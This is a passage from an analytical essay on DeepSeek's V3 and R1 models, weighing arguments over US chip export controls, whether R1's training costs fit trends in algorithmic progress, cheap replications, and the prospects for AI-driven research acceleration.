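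Amodei's claim that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips is harder to accept. Government sources told CSIS that the officials behind the October 2022 rules expected to limit Chinese customers to the V100, a 2017 chip. Under that plan, DeepSeek could not have legally bought the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. Allen supports the controls, but he attributed much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in those first rules.

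In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim blamed the year in which Nvidia could still legally sell the H800 to China. According to CSIS, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion over roughly that year, although some of those chips had nothing to do with AI. Lin and Heim argued that if the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s. H100s have about 6.7 times the computing performance of H20s.

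If an earlier ban on the H800 had left DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s, 2,048 of them would have needed about 380 days instead of 57, assuming they ran at the same fraction of peak speed as the H800s. Finishing in 57 days would have required nearly 14,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had up to 30,000, delivered or on order. An earlier ban would therefore probably have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but it might not have prevented it.

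Other supporters of the controls doubted that one model was a fair test. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, argued that the controls were always unlikely to stop a single Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score, because reasoning models depend on an algorithm that skilled researchers can find for themselves, and no rule can prevent that. In his view, the economic and military benefits come from running models for millions of people, which requires a great many chips.

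Most of these supporters also thought the rules had many loopholes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a think tank post from 30 January, called for a ban on the H20, a law against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies over the internet, and better tools for the Bureau of Industry and Security. Allen noted that the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget just under $200 million to police trillions of dollars of trade. These supporters saw the black market and chip rentals, which Villasenor had cited as reasons to give up on this approach, as problems to fix.

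### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Villasenor's strongest claim was that the controls had helped DeepSeek by making chips scarce. DeepSeek's work to get around the H800's slow interconnect is some direct evidence for this. Its engineers also wrote some of their code in PTX, a lower-level language than CUDA, which most programmers use to control Nvidia chips. Allen described this as extremely difficult and rarely attempted.

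Several supporters of the controls conceded that chip limits had encouraged some innovation in China. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after running its policy research, told ChinaTalk that necessity had forced DeepSeek to find some techniques perhaps sooner than American companies did. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND said the limits had pushed Chinese firms to concentrate on efficiency, while other RAND researchers argued that the controls had not backfired.

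The interconnect explains only part of what DeepSeek did. Any laboratory, however many chips it had, would want to store a model's memory more compactly or calculate with shorter numbers, and American laboratories were working on efficiency too. Allen added that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls, because its trading profits depended on speed. The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but they can't explain why the engineers cared about efficiency.

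Amodei went further, writing that DeepSeek's engineers "were not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" because its 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. That comparison counts every chip equally. If up to 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, and an H20 does less than a sixth of the training work of an H100, the fleet was worth about 24,500 H100s for training, and the factor of two or three becomes four to six. The chip counts are unconfirmed estimates, but if they are right, DeepSeek was more constrained than Amodei suggested.

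His position is also hard to reconcile with another argument on his own side. Lin and Heim and the Foundation for American Innovation both quoted Liang's complaint about the chip ban as evidence that the controls were hurting. If DeepSeek was hardly constrained, the controls had not yet achieved much against it, but if it was badly constrained, scarcity could well have influenced its research. The two arguments are compatible only if the shortage was mild while DeepSeek trained V3 and would become worse later. Villasenor had the opposite problem, since easy access to black-market and rented chips would have removed the scarcity he credited with DeepSeek's success. His argument holds only if those sources relieved just part of the shortage, which is probably what happened.

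Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute because of inefficiency in model design, training and the use of data. This estimate was often misread. In a guest post for ChinaTalk, Heim and the policy researcher Sihao Huang cited it as a fourfold compute disadvantage, and Allen cited a similar figure as the penalty for using H800s. The laboratories had lived with chip limits for well over a year, so their inefficiency counts a little against the idea that scarcity quickly makes engineers efficient.

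The most common reply to Villasenor was to take his argument to an absurd conclusion. If fewer chips are better, Brundage asked, "why don't we just take away all the American companies' chips?" Lin and Heim similarly argued that if having less compute made for better innovation, start-ups would lead the industry. This reply rebuts the claim that DeepSeek was better off overall with fewer chips, but not the more modest claim that scarcity turned Chinese research towards methods that later proved valuable. Villasenor mostly made the modest claim, writing that the rules could "in some respects" have the opposite of their intended effect, but his policy conclusion needs the stronger one.

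Research published later supports the modest claim better than the strong one. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to Americans, towards compressing models and running and adapting them with little compute. It also reports that around major US policy announcements, the weekly rate at which developers made their own copies of open language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Both findings are associations, and Chinese developers may have had other reasons to turn to open models in those years.

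*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But the study did not cover AI developers, and spending more on research doesn't necessarily lead to more technical progress. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the scarcity argument in evolutionary terms, calling the controls a "selection pressure". It cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to operate as American ones, and attributes the difference directly to hardware limits. The estimate alone can't establish that cause, since many companies were looking for the same savings.

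None of this research shows how far DeepSeek would have got with all the chips it wanted. Allen thought it "entirely possible" that China would already have been ahead without the controls, because before they began China was spending nearly as much on data centres as the United States and publishing nearly as many highly cited papers. Nobody can check that either, but people who make the scarcity argument need to answer it.

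### When the rules could take effect

Much of the case for waiting to judge the controls was about timing. Heim and Huang wrote that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. Companies use a data centre for years, and in January 2025 Chinese companies were still running centres with tens of thousands of chips bought before the restrictions, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when the Chinese centres needed upgrading or expanding.

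The Foundation for American Innovation argued in a post that the controls "have not yet had an opportunity to fully bite". A new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, and Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwell, the successor to the H100. The October 2023 rules set a fixed legal limit on performance, so each new generation would widen the gap between the chips American and Chinese companies could buy.

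Stockpiling lengthened the delay. The Atlantic Council drew a parallel with Chinese chipmakers, which had bought lithography machines, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML before restrictions began. Chinese buyers also had months to stock up on high-bandwidth memory, because reports of a planned ban appeared in the summer of 2024 but the ban did not take effect until December. Allen compared this to a government that debates a surprise attack and settles on "attacking without the surprise".

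The timing argument is right about R1 itself, because a model trained on H800s is almost no evidence about the rules that later banned them. But a supporter of the controls could use the same argument indefinitely, since Chinese companies will always have some chips bought before the latest rule. The argument is testable only if it includes a date by which the controls should affect Chinese models. The Atlantic Council, citing researchers on Chinese AI, expected the effect on frontier models to show in a couple of years, and Amodei named 2026 and 2027.

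Delay also gives China time to make its own chips. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk asked Amodei about Nvidia's argument that every chip it couldn't sell in China meant another customer for its Chinese rival Huawei. He agreed that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought this would hardly matter because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest.

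His defence of the controls therefore depends on a forecast of when extremely capable AI will arrive. If it arrives by 2030, a few years' lead in chips could matter a great deal, but if it arrives in 2045, the controls will have given China a strong reason to build a chip industry and may have achieved little. People who called the controls futile seldom mentioned a date. Ding spoke about history in general, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) makes the same point at more length, arguing that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run and that there is little evidence that a gap in chip performance will last.

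Many supporters of the controls would accept that. Allen wrote that export controls could at best slow and disrupt China's efforts to smuggle chips and make its own. The two sides disagreed less about whether China would eventually catch up than about how much the delay was worth.

### Whether efficiency favours whoever has more chips

Some people concluded from R1 that chips now mattered less, which would make controlling them pointless. The usual reply was that better methods are most useful to whoever has the most chips. The Foundation for American Innovation compared DeepSeek to a Henry Ford who had found how to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, which would make large oil reserves more valuable. Heim and Huang distinguished an "access effect", which lets a company with few chips reach a level of capability that used to need many, from a "performance effect", which lets a company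 with many chips reach a level that nobody could reach before.

Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, which Heim wrote with another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, goes further and says that DeepSeek's advances make compute more important. Whether that follows depends on how performance rises with compute. Amodei gave a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. This can be written as

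score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(spending in $ millions × efficiency)

Suppose an American laboratory spends $100 million and a Chinese one $10 million, and their models score 60 and 40. If both laboratories become four times as efficient, the scores rise to 72 and 52. The American laboratory is still 20 points ahead, so the benefit of having more money hasn't changed. But if a model can do something dangerous only above a score of 50, both laboratories can now build such a model, whereas only the American one could before.

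On this simple curve, efficiency gains don't undermine export controls meant to preserve a lead, but they do undermine controls meant to keep a particular ability out of China, since those can only delay its arrival. Heim and Huang accepted this, writing that AI capabilities would inevitably spread and that governments also had to prepare their defences.

The example assumes that both sides share the gain. With DeepSeek's methods they largely did, since DeepSeek published them and, according to Allen, American companies were already using them. This weakens Villasenor's warning that China would one day combine its own chips with superior methods, because Americans could use those methods too. American laboratories publish less, so their discoveries reach China more slowly.

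*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) adds experimental evidence. It divides training improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute, and tests some of each on small language models. Together, the first kind gave the same benefit as up to 3.5 times as much compute. The second kind made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on larger ones. The paper puts mixture of experts, the design that V3 uses, in the second group because its largest benefits appear in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. V3 used more than 30 times that many.

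The results support a middle position. A country with limited chips can keep improving its models, but it would do so more slowly because some of the most valuable methods need large clusters. The experiments used models far smaller than V3, and the team relied on published comparisons for the largest scales.

Chips matter most directly when people use a model. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies typically used 60% to 80% of their compute to run models, even before reasoning models made each answer longer. DeepSeek temporarily had to stop accepting new users after its app became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had probably run out of computing capacity. He compared it with OpenAI, which was serving 400 million people a week. His explanation is plausible, but he offered no direct evidence.

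### Leaky, unworkable or harmful

Brundage complained to ChinaTalk that people were treating every flaw in the controls as proof that they did more harm than good. "Imperfect is not the same as counterproductive", he said. In January 2025 critics often made three different claims together, and R1 is much better evidence for some than for others.

| Claim | Who made it | What R1 adds |
|---|---|---|
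| The rules as written were leaky | Almost everyone, including Lin and Heim, Ball and Allen | Strong evidence of one gap, the year of legal H800 sales; little evidence about smuggling |
| Export controls cannot work | Ding, and Villasenor for the long run | Evidence that they could not keep every Chinese company away from the frontier; almost none about clusters of a million chips |
| Export controls do harm | Villasenor | Evidence that they influenced DeepSeek's engineering; none that China was better off with fewer chips |

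There was no serious dispute that the rules were leaky, but DeepSeek's results could be explained without smuggled chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls, and calculated that its training methods could deliver the reported efficiency on H800s. It also warned that it is very hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it.

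Whether the controls worked depends on what they were meant to do. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* quotes both the official aim of "maintaining as large of a lead as possible" over China and the more ambitious idea of choking off China's access to the future of AI. R1 is good evidence that the more ambitious aim failed, since a Chinese company had matched o1 within months. It is weaker evidence that the official aim failed, because a lead can shrink and still be larger than it would have been without the controls. Amodei thought V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and people would disagree about whether a lead of that size is a success.

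A single model can't show whether the controls did harm, because that requires a comparison with a world without them. Villasenor's point about lost sales is easier to examine. Allen replied that Nvidia had been selling every chip it could get made since 2022, so a chip that did not go to China went to another customer, usually an American one. If so, Nvidia lost little revenue, and American laboratories got more chips. The reply is convincing while the shortage lasts, but once Nvidia can make more chips than its other customers want, the controls will reduce its sales.

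The evidence for a different kind of harm was better. Ball and Atalan, who disagreed about how well the controls had worked, both worried that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would push third countries towards Chinese technology. Atalan counted 150 countries in the rule's middle tier, which faced new difficulties in buying advanced chips. R1 was relevant only because a good, free Chinese model made Chinese technology more attractive.

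*The Diplomat* argued that controls could obstruct Chinese companies and still fail as a strategy. They had made it hard for those companies to copy the expensive American approach, so the companies had turned to cheap models that run on modest chips. China might then gain more by spreading AI through its economy than the United States gained by having the best model. Allen also thought the United States could lose despite its controls, but because they were too weak. He called strict rules with large loopholes and poor enforcement the worst choice, because the United States would suffer almost all the policy's downsides without slowing China down.

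### What each side predicted for 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the controls made most of the specific forecasts.

| Forecast | Source | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The difference in chips between DeepSeek and American companies will grow greatly with the next generation of clusters | Amodei | Estimates of each side's compute |
| Several companies can make good reasoning models only for a short time, while the method is still cheap | Amodei | Whether Chinese reasoning models fall behind |
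| The gap between the best American and Chinese models "could widen yet again" as Blackwell chips arrive | Ball | The capability gap in months |
| The United States cannot expect a lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls | Allen | The capability gap in months |
| Chinese companies will have trouble serving large numbers of users | Heim and Huang, Atalan | Outages, usage limits and prices |
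| China will have millions of Huawei's Ascend AI chips within a year or two | Allen | Production estimates |
| China will do especially well at spreading cheap AI through its economy | The Diplomat | Adoption by companies and public bodies |

Those who said the controls had failed gave few dates. Villasenor did not say when China would make its own leading-edge chips. But if scarcity produces better methods, as he argued, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies should have kept releasing models close to the American frontier in 2025 and 2026, even as the rules tightened. The opposing argument implies that the Chinese companies should have started to fall behind once American companies were training on Blackwell chips.

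A gap that stayed at several months would be hard to interpret, because it would fit both Villasenor's argument and Allen's limit of a year or two. A gap that grew well beyond a year would count against Villasenor, and one that closed under strictly enforced rules would count against Amodei and Ball. Amodei wrote about "well-enforced" controls and wanted the H20 banned, so if the United States kept selling capable chips to China, a small gap would be weaker evidence that controls cannot work.

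Amodei's test was whether China could get millions of chips, and the result depends heavily on which chips count. According to Allen, Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024 alone, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s for training. Allen's sources also said that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million AI chip dies, the silicon pieces inside a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, which leaves roughly 750,000 working chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that each had about 60% of an H100's performance for running models but was unattractive for training them. Counted equally, these chips put China close to having millions by early 2025, but it was still far from that in capacity for training the largest models.

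## Breakthrough, expected step or hype

Amodei argued for export controls on the assumption that R1 had not changed how fast AI was improving. Many people who read the news in late January thought it had. Some people saw R1 as a breakthrough that had suddenly made the best AI cheap, others as an ordinary step in a long decline in costs, and others as a good copy of o1 whose importance the press had exaggerated.

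### The case for a jump

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist behind the early web browser Netscape, was among R1's most prominent admirers. He called it "one of the most amazing" breakthroughs he had ever seen, according to The Tribune's *DeepSeek's R1*. On 26 January he also called it "AI's Sputnik moment", which Fortune (2025) took to mean that China had caught up with the United States and might soon pass it. The description of his firm's podcast *DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?* mentioned claims that DeepSeek's methods were 45 times more efficient.

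Other commentators were struck by how few resources DeepSeek seemed to have needed. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called the small team and small budget perhaps the most interesting thing about R1. If $6 million and 2,048 second-best chips were enough to build what had cost American companies far more, many more organisations could afford to build frontier AI.

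Some researchers were impressed instead by what R1 revealed about how reasoning models can be trained. Ball recalled that when OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, many observers assumed its method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. R1 showed that the method was probably quite simple. Ball thought the "staggering fact" was that a language model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without anyone teaching it how. He complained that the mainstream press had paid little attention to this since o1.

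The most developed version of this argument came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of problems unlike anything in a model's training data. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) called R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, "significantly more important than R1". R1-Zero scored 14% on the test and R1 15.8%, while GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, scored 5%. The foundation had previously guessed that developers trained models like o1 partly on reasoning steps labelled by experts. Experts are slow and expensive, and can label only the subjects they know. Without expert labels, R1-Zero did nearly as well as R1, which suggested that developers could improve reasoning by adding compute alone.

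ARC Prize went further, arguing that if a computer can check a reasoning model's answers, the correct ones are good new training data. Paying customers would cover the cost of producing this data, and the company with the most customers could improve its models fastest.

The peer-reviewed R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), supports part of this. In its tests, R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). But R1-Zero was much worse than R1 at following instructions (46.6% against 83.3%) and had a lower programming contest rating (1,444 against 2,029). It also started from V3, whose pre-training data already included a great deal of human reasoning. Guo and colleagues thought the way to bring out a pre-trained model's abilities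 was to supply hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute. A contract or a business plan has no reliable checker, so R1-Zero's result is hard to extend to such work.

### Amodei's calculation

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Developers regularly find ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Most save little, some halve it, and occasionally one cuts it by a factor of ten. In 2020 his team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that the factor was now about 4.

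From there the calculation has three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the American models closest to V3, were up to a year old. At a fourfold fall per year, an equally good model should now cost a third or a quarter as much.
2. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put it about a factor of 2 behind on the scaling curve, meaning that the American companies could have matched it with about half of what they spent.
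3. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a model like V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as its American rivals.

Amodei gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's", so its ratio to V3's $5.576 million depends on what he meant by a few.

| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | It cost this many times as much as V3 |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 |
| $30 million | 5.4 |
| $40 million | 7.2 |
| $50 million | 9.0 |

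The ratio reaches 8 only if Sonnet cost about $45 million or more. Amodei therefore concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Amodei was slightly hard on DeepSeek, though. In the same essay he wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold per year, a model should be 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper after that interval, not 3 to 4 times. Doubling this to allow for V3's lower quality gives an expected cost ratio of 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million and a little ahead of it if Sonnet cost $40 million. The factor of 2 for quality was also Amodei's personal judgement, although he thought it generous to DeepSeek, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. Hugging Face's sceptical post *Anthropic CEO* summed up his view of DeepSeek's technology as "meh" and replied that Chinese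 models might soon take the lead.

Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" of the two models and said people should have taken notice of it in December. He also thought it significant that the first company to demonstrate the expected fall in costs was Chinese, which had never happened before.

### The crossover point

Amodei explained R1 separately. Companies had been scaling up pre-training for years, he argued, and the next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and everyone was still spending so little on it that "$1M instead of $0.1M" was enough for huge gains.

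If each tenfold increase in spending improves a model by about the same amount, going from $0.1 million to $1 million helps about as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, at a thousandth of the extra cost. While spending on this stage of training is still low, a small company with a good base model can therefore keep up with a rich one. Amodei called this moment a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, because companies were already working to raise their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

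Independent work supported him on R1's cost. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025) that the reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million. He had to guess how many answers the model wrote, and assumed 64 for each of 1,024 problems per training step. Figures DeepSeek later disclosed imply about a hundredth as many answers over the whole of R1-Zero's training. Yet training R1 on top of V3 still cost $294,000, about a third of Erdil's estimate, so DeepSeek's chips must have been much less busy than he assumed. Either way, hundreds of organisations could afford the sum, provided they had a model as good as V3 to start from.

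### The case for hype

People who thought R1 was overrated mainly argued that the press had mistaken the cost of one training run for the cost of building the model, that V3 had probably learned from OpenAI's outputs, and that R1 imitated o1. On the second point, Ball noted that V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model.

Commentators disagreed about whether replicating o1 counted against R1. The day after the release, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* celebrated R1 as the true replication of o1 that researchers had been waiting for. Amodei also wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1, but gave this as a reason for finding it much less interesting than V3. OpenAI had not published its method, so DeepSeek had to work out its own. But DeepSeek knew that a method existed, which OpenAI had not known when it started.

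Critics also doubted that R1 was as good as o1. Alice Han wrote in Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* that R1 had beaten o1 on three well-known benchmarks but reportedly did worse in private tests of real-world tasks. R1 also did worse on ARC Prize's test, scoring 15.8%, while o1 scored 20.5%, 31% or 35% depending on how long it was allowed to think. Erdil counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek had published results for both models, and o1 did better on six. He expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the tests that suit them.

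The price gap exaggerated the difference in technology. Erdil thought R1 was about 30 times cheaper than o1 mostly because OpenAI charged a large margin and DeepSeek charged almost none. ARC Prize's costs for running R1 work out to about $10 per million tokens, compared with DeepSeek's price of $2.19 for output, presumably because it paid another company to run the model. On ARC Prize's test, o1 at its lowest setting cost seven times as much per problem as R1.

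Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* made the more general criticism that the "breakthrough" framing could become fixed before anyone had checked the facts. After Dolly the sheep was cloned in 1997, for example, fears about human cloning soon led many jurisdictions to ban it, although there was no evidence that it could be done. The article also pointed to evidence that the AI investment boom might be nearing its end, which turned out to be wrong. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

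### What can be true together

These readings are largely compatible. DeepSeek could have followed OpenAI's lead, spent roughly what the trend predicted and still have been the first to show openly how to train a reasoning model. A misreported training cost for V3 does not make R1-Zero's results less interesting, because they concern what reinforcement learning can do.

Two disagreements remain. A 45-fold fall in costs in one step would break the trend Amodei described, but a 5-fold or 8-fold fall would fit it. R1-Zero might also mean that progress was about to speed up, which Amodei's calculation doesn't cover.

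### How fast costs were already falling

When R1 came out, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was Epoch AI's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 231 models by how well they predicted text and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of about 3 a year. The plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found a similar rate of decline in the cost of running models. It used only open models, so that changes in profit margins would not distort the result, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

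Later estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the factor at about 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly developers matched a known level of capability with less compute, as DeepSeek did with V3. It found a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, including the gains from distillation and later training. Those years include DeepSeek's own models, so the estimate partly measures DeepSeek's own progress. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence, which he called "pretty shoddy", in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on a factor of about 10 a year.

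| Estimate | Subject | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training | About 3 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | About 3 times |
| Amodei | Training | About 4 times (a guess) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | About 6 times (2 to 50) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
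| MIRI | Matching earlier models, all training | 16 to 60 times |

Some of this agreement may be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, noted that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, Amodei's guess and *The Price of Progress* all imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but it did not accept Epoch AI's or Amodei's figure for training. It estimated that improved learning algorithms had brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Ho thought that much of the measured progress came from better training data. He also relied on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size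 and the amount of training text. However, that figure comes from tiny experiments extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

Even so, the range is narrow enough to test whether V3's cost fits the expected rate of progress. The table shows how many times cheaper V3 should have been than Sonnet at three rates of progress, assuming V3 was trained nine months later.

| Yearly factor | If V3 was as good as Sonnet | If V3 was a factor of 2 behind |
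|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

Sonnet probably cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. At the slowest rate, with no adjustment for quality, V3 was ahead of the trend, perhaps by a factor of 4. At the fastest rate, it was roughly on trend or behind. None of these rates is close to a 45-fold fall in under a year. Erdil also judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. The evidence on cost best supports Amodei's reading, though V3 may have been somewhat better than an average step.

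There does seem to have been a jump in reasoning, however. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's models to their test scores, and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as it had. Across models and tests, they put the gain at around ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Ordinary progress is a factor of 3 or 4 a year, so a tenfold gain is worth about two years of it. But OpenAI made that jump in September 2024, and R1 showed four months later that others could make it too.

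### The cheap replications

Within days of R1's release, researchers were reproducing parts of it for very little money. In the most famous attempt, a University of California, Berkeley team led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan trained a small model on a number puzzle from the game show Countdown. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team had replicated the R1 model for under $30, but Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The experiment showed that the training method works on a small scale, but a model trained on one puzzle can't do most of what R1 does.

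Many of the stronger replications took a shortcut by training existing models to imitate reasoning written by R1 itself, as DeepSeek had done to make its own smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the new training sets consisted of problems with reasoning written by R1. All the models below started from 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

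| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1,400,000 | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | About 76,000, then 3,600 | 73.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |

LIMO chose its 817 examples very carefully, from human experts, R1 and other models. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's result with about a tenth of the examples. Only Light-R1 and LIMO describe removing well-known test questions from the training data, so the AM score may be somewhat inflated.

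Reinforcement learning without examples worked less well at this scale. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the best open model trained in the style of R1-Zero, which had 7 billion parameters, scored 43.3% on the same competition. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size scored 55.5%.

The replications support Amodei's claim that the reasoning stage was cheap for anyone with a good base model, and the claim by researchers that the method was simple and now open to all. They provide little evidence about the cost of V3, since every team in the survey's comparison started from a model that somebody else had paid to pre-train. Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that DeepSeek had not released its training data or the settings for the later stages, so outsiders could reproduce R1's approach but not R1 itself.

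### What later reasoning models cost

Amodei expected the cheap period to end quickly, and costs at the frontier did rise. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Epoch AI took this figure to mean compute for the reasoning stage alone. It calculated that, at that pace, compute for reasoning would catch up with the largest training budgets within about a year, and growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

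Companies that learned from the leaders' models could still produce good models cheaply. Nvidia used 140,000 H100 hours on the reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, almost as many as DeepSeek had used for R1, and got comparable scores. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed less than 0.01% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Both companies had first trained their models on reasoning written by a stronger model, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. The crossover point had thus passed only for companies trying to set records.

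Total budgets kept growing too, as Amodei had predicted when he wrote that companies would spend any savings on smarter models. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Training compute did not always rise from one model to the next, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

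### Cheaper is different from faster

Making a given level of ability cheaper to reach is different from raising the best available ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures the first as the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed score, and the second as the rise in score for a fixed amount of compute. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, a company can match a $100 million model for $25 million, but the best score rises only if somebody still spends the $100 million.

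R1 made an existing level of reasoning much cheaper and more widely available, but it did not raise the highest level anyone had reached. In December 2024 OpenAI had already shown a preview of o3 that scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's test at about $20 per problem, and 87.5% at about $3,400. R1 scored 15.8% on the same test at six cents per problem.

A single model also could not show that progress was speeding up, because measuring a change in speed takes at least three points in time. Using a longer record, Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its general index of capabilities had improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more spending on reinforcement learning. Ball was therefore right that R1 belonged to a period of faster progress, but that period had begun nine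 months before R1's release.

Some people expect AI progress to accelerate once AI systems do the research that improves AI. R1-Zero is slightly relevant because it improved by learning from its own answers, and DeepSeek then used its models to write most of the 800,000 examples that trained R1. But DeepSeek's researchers chose the problems, designed the rewards and planned the stages. A model that learns from its own correct answers gets better at those kinds of problem, but that is far from inventing a better training method.

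Ho explained that a self-sustaining acceleration depends on a number, *r*, where doubling all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI training by 2 to the power *r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement produces enough extra research effort to make the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, the acceleration dies out. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Faster algorithmic progress, such as Ho's factor of 10 a year, raises the estimates. But if much of that progress came from using more compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, then extra researchers, human or artificial, would achieve less without extra chips. Ho concluded that a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had thought, though he still put the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15%.

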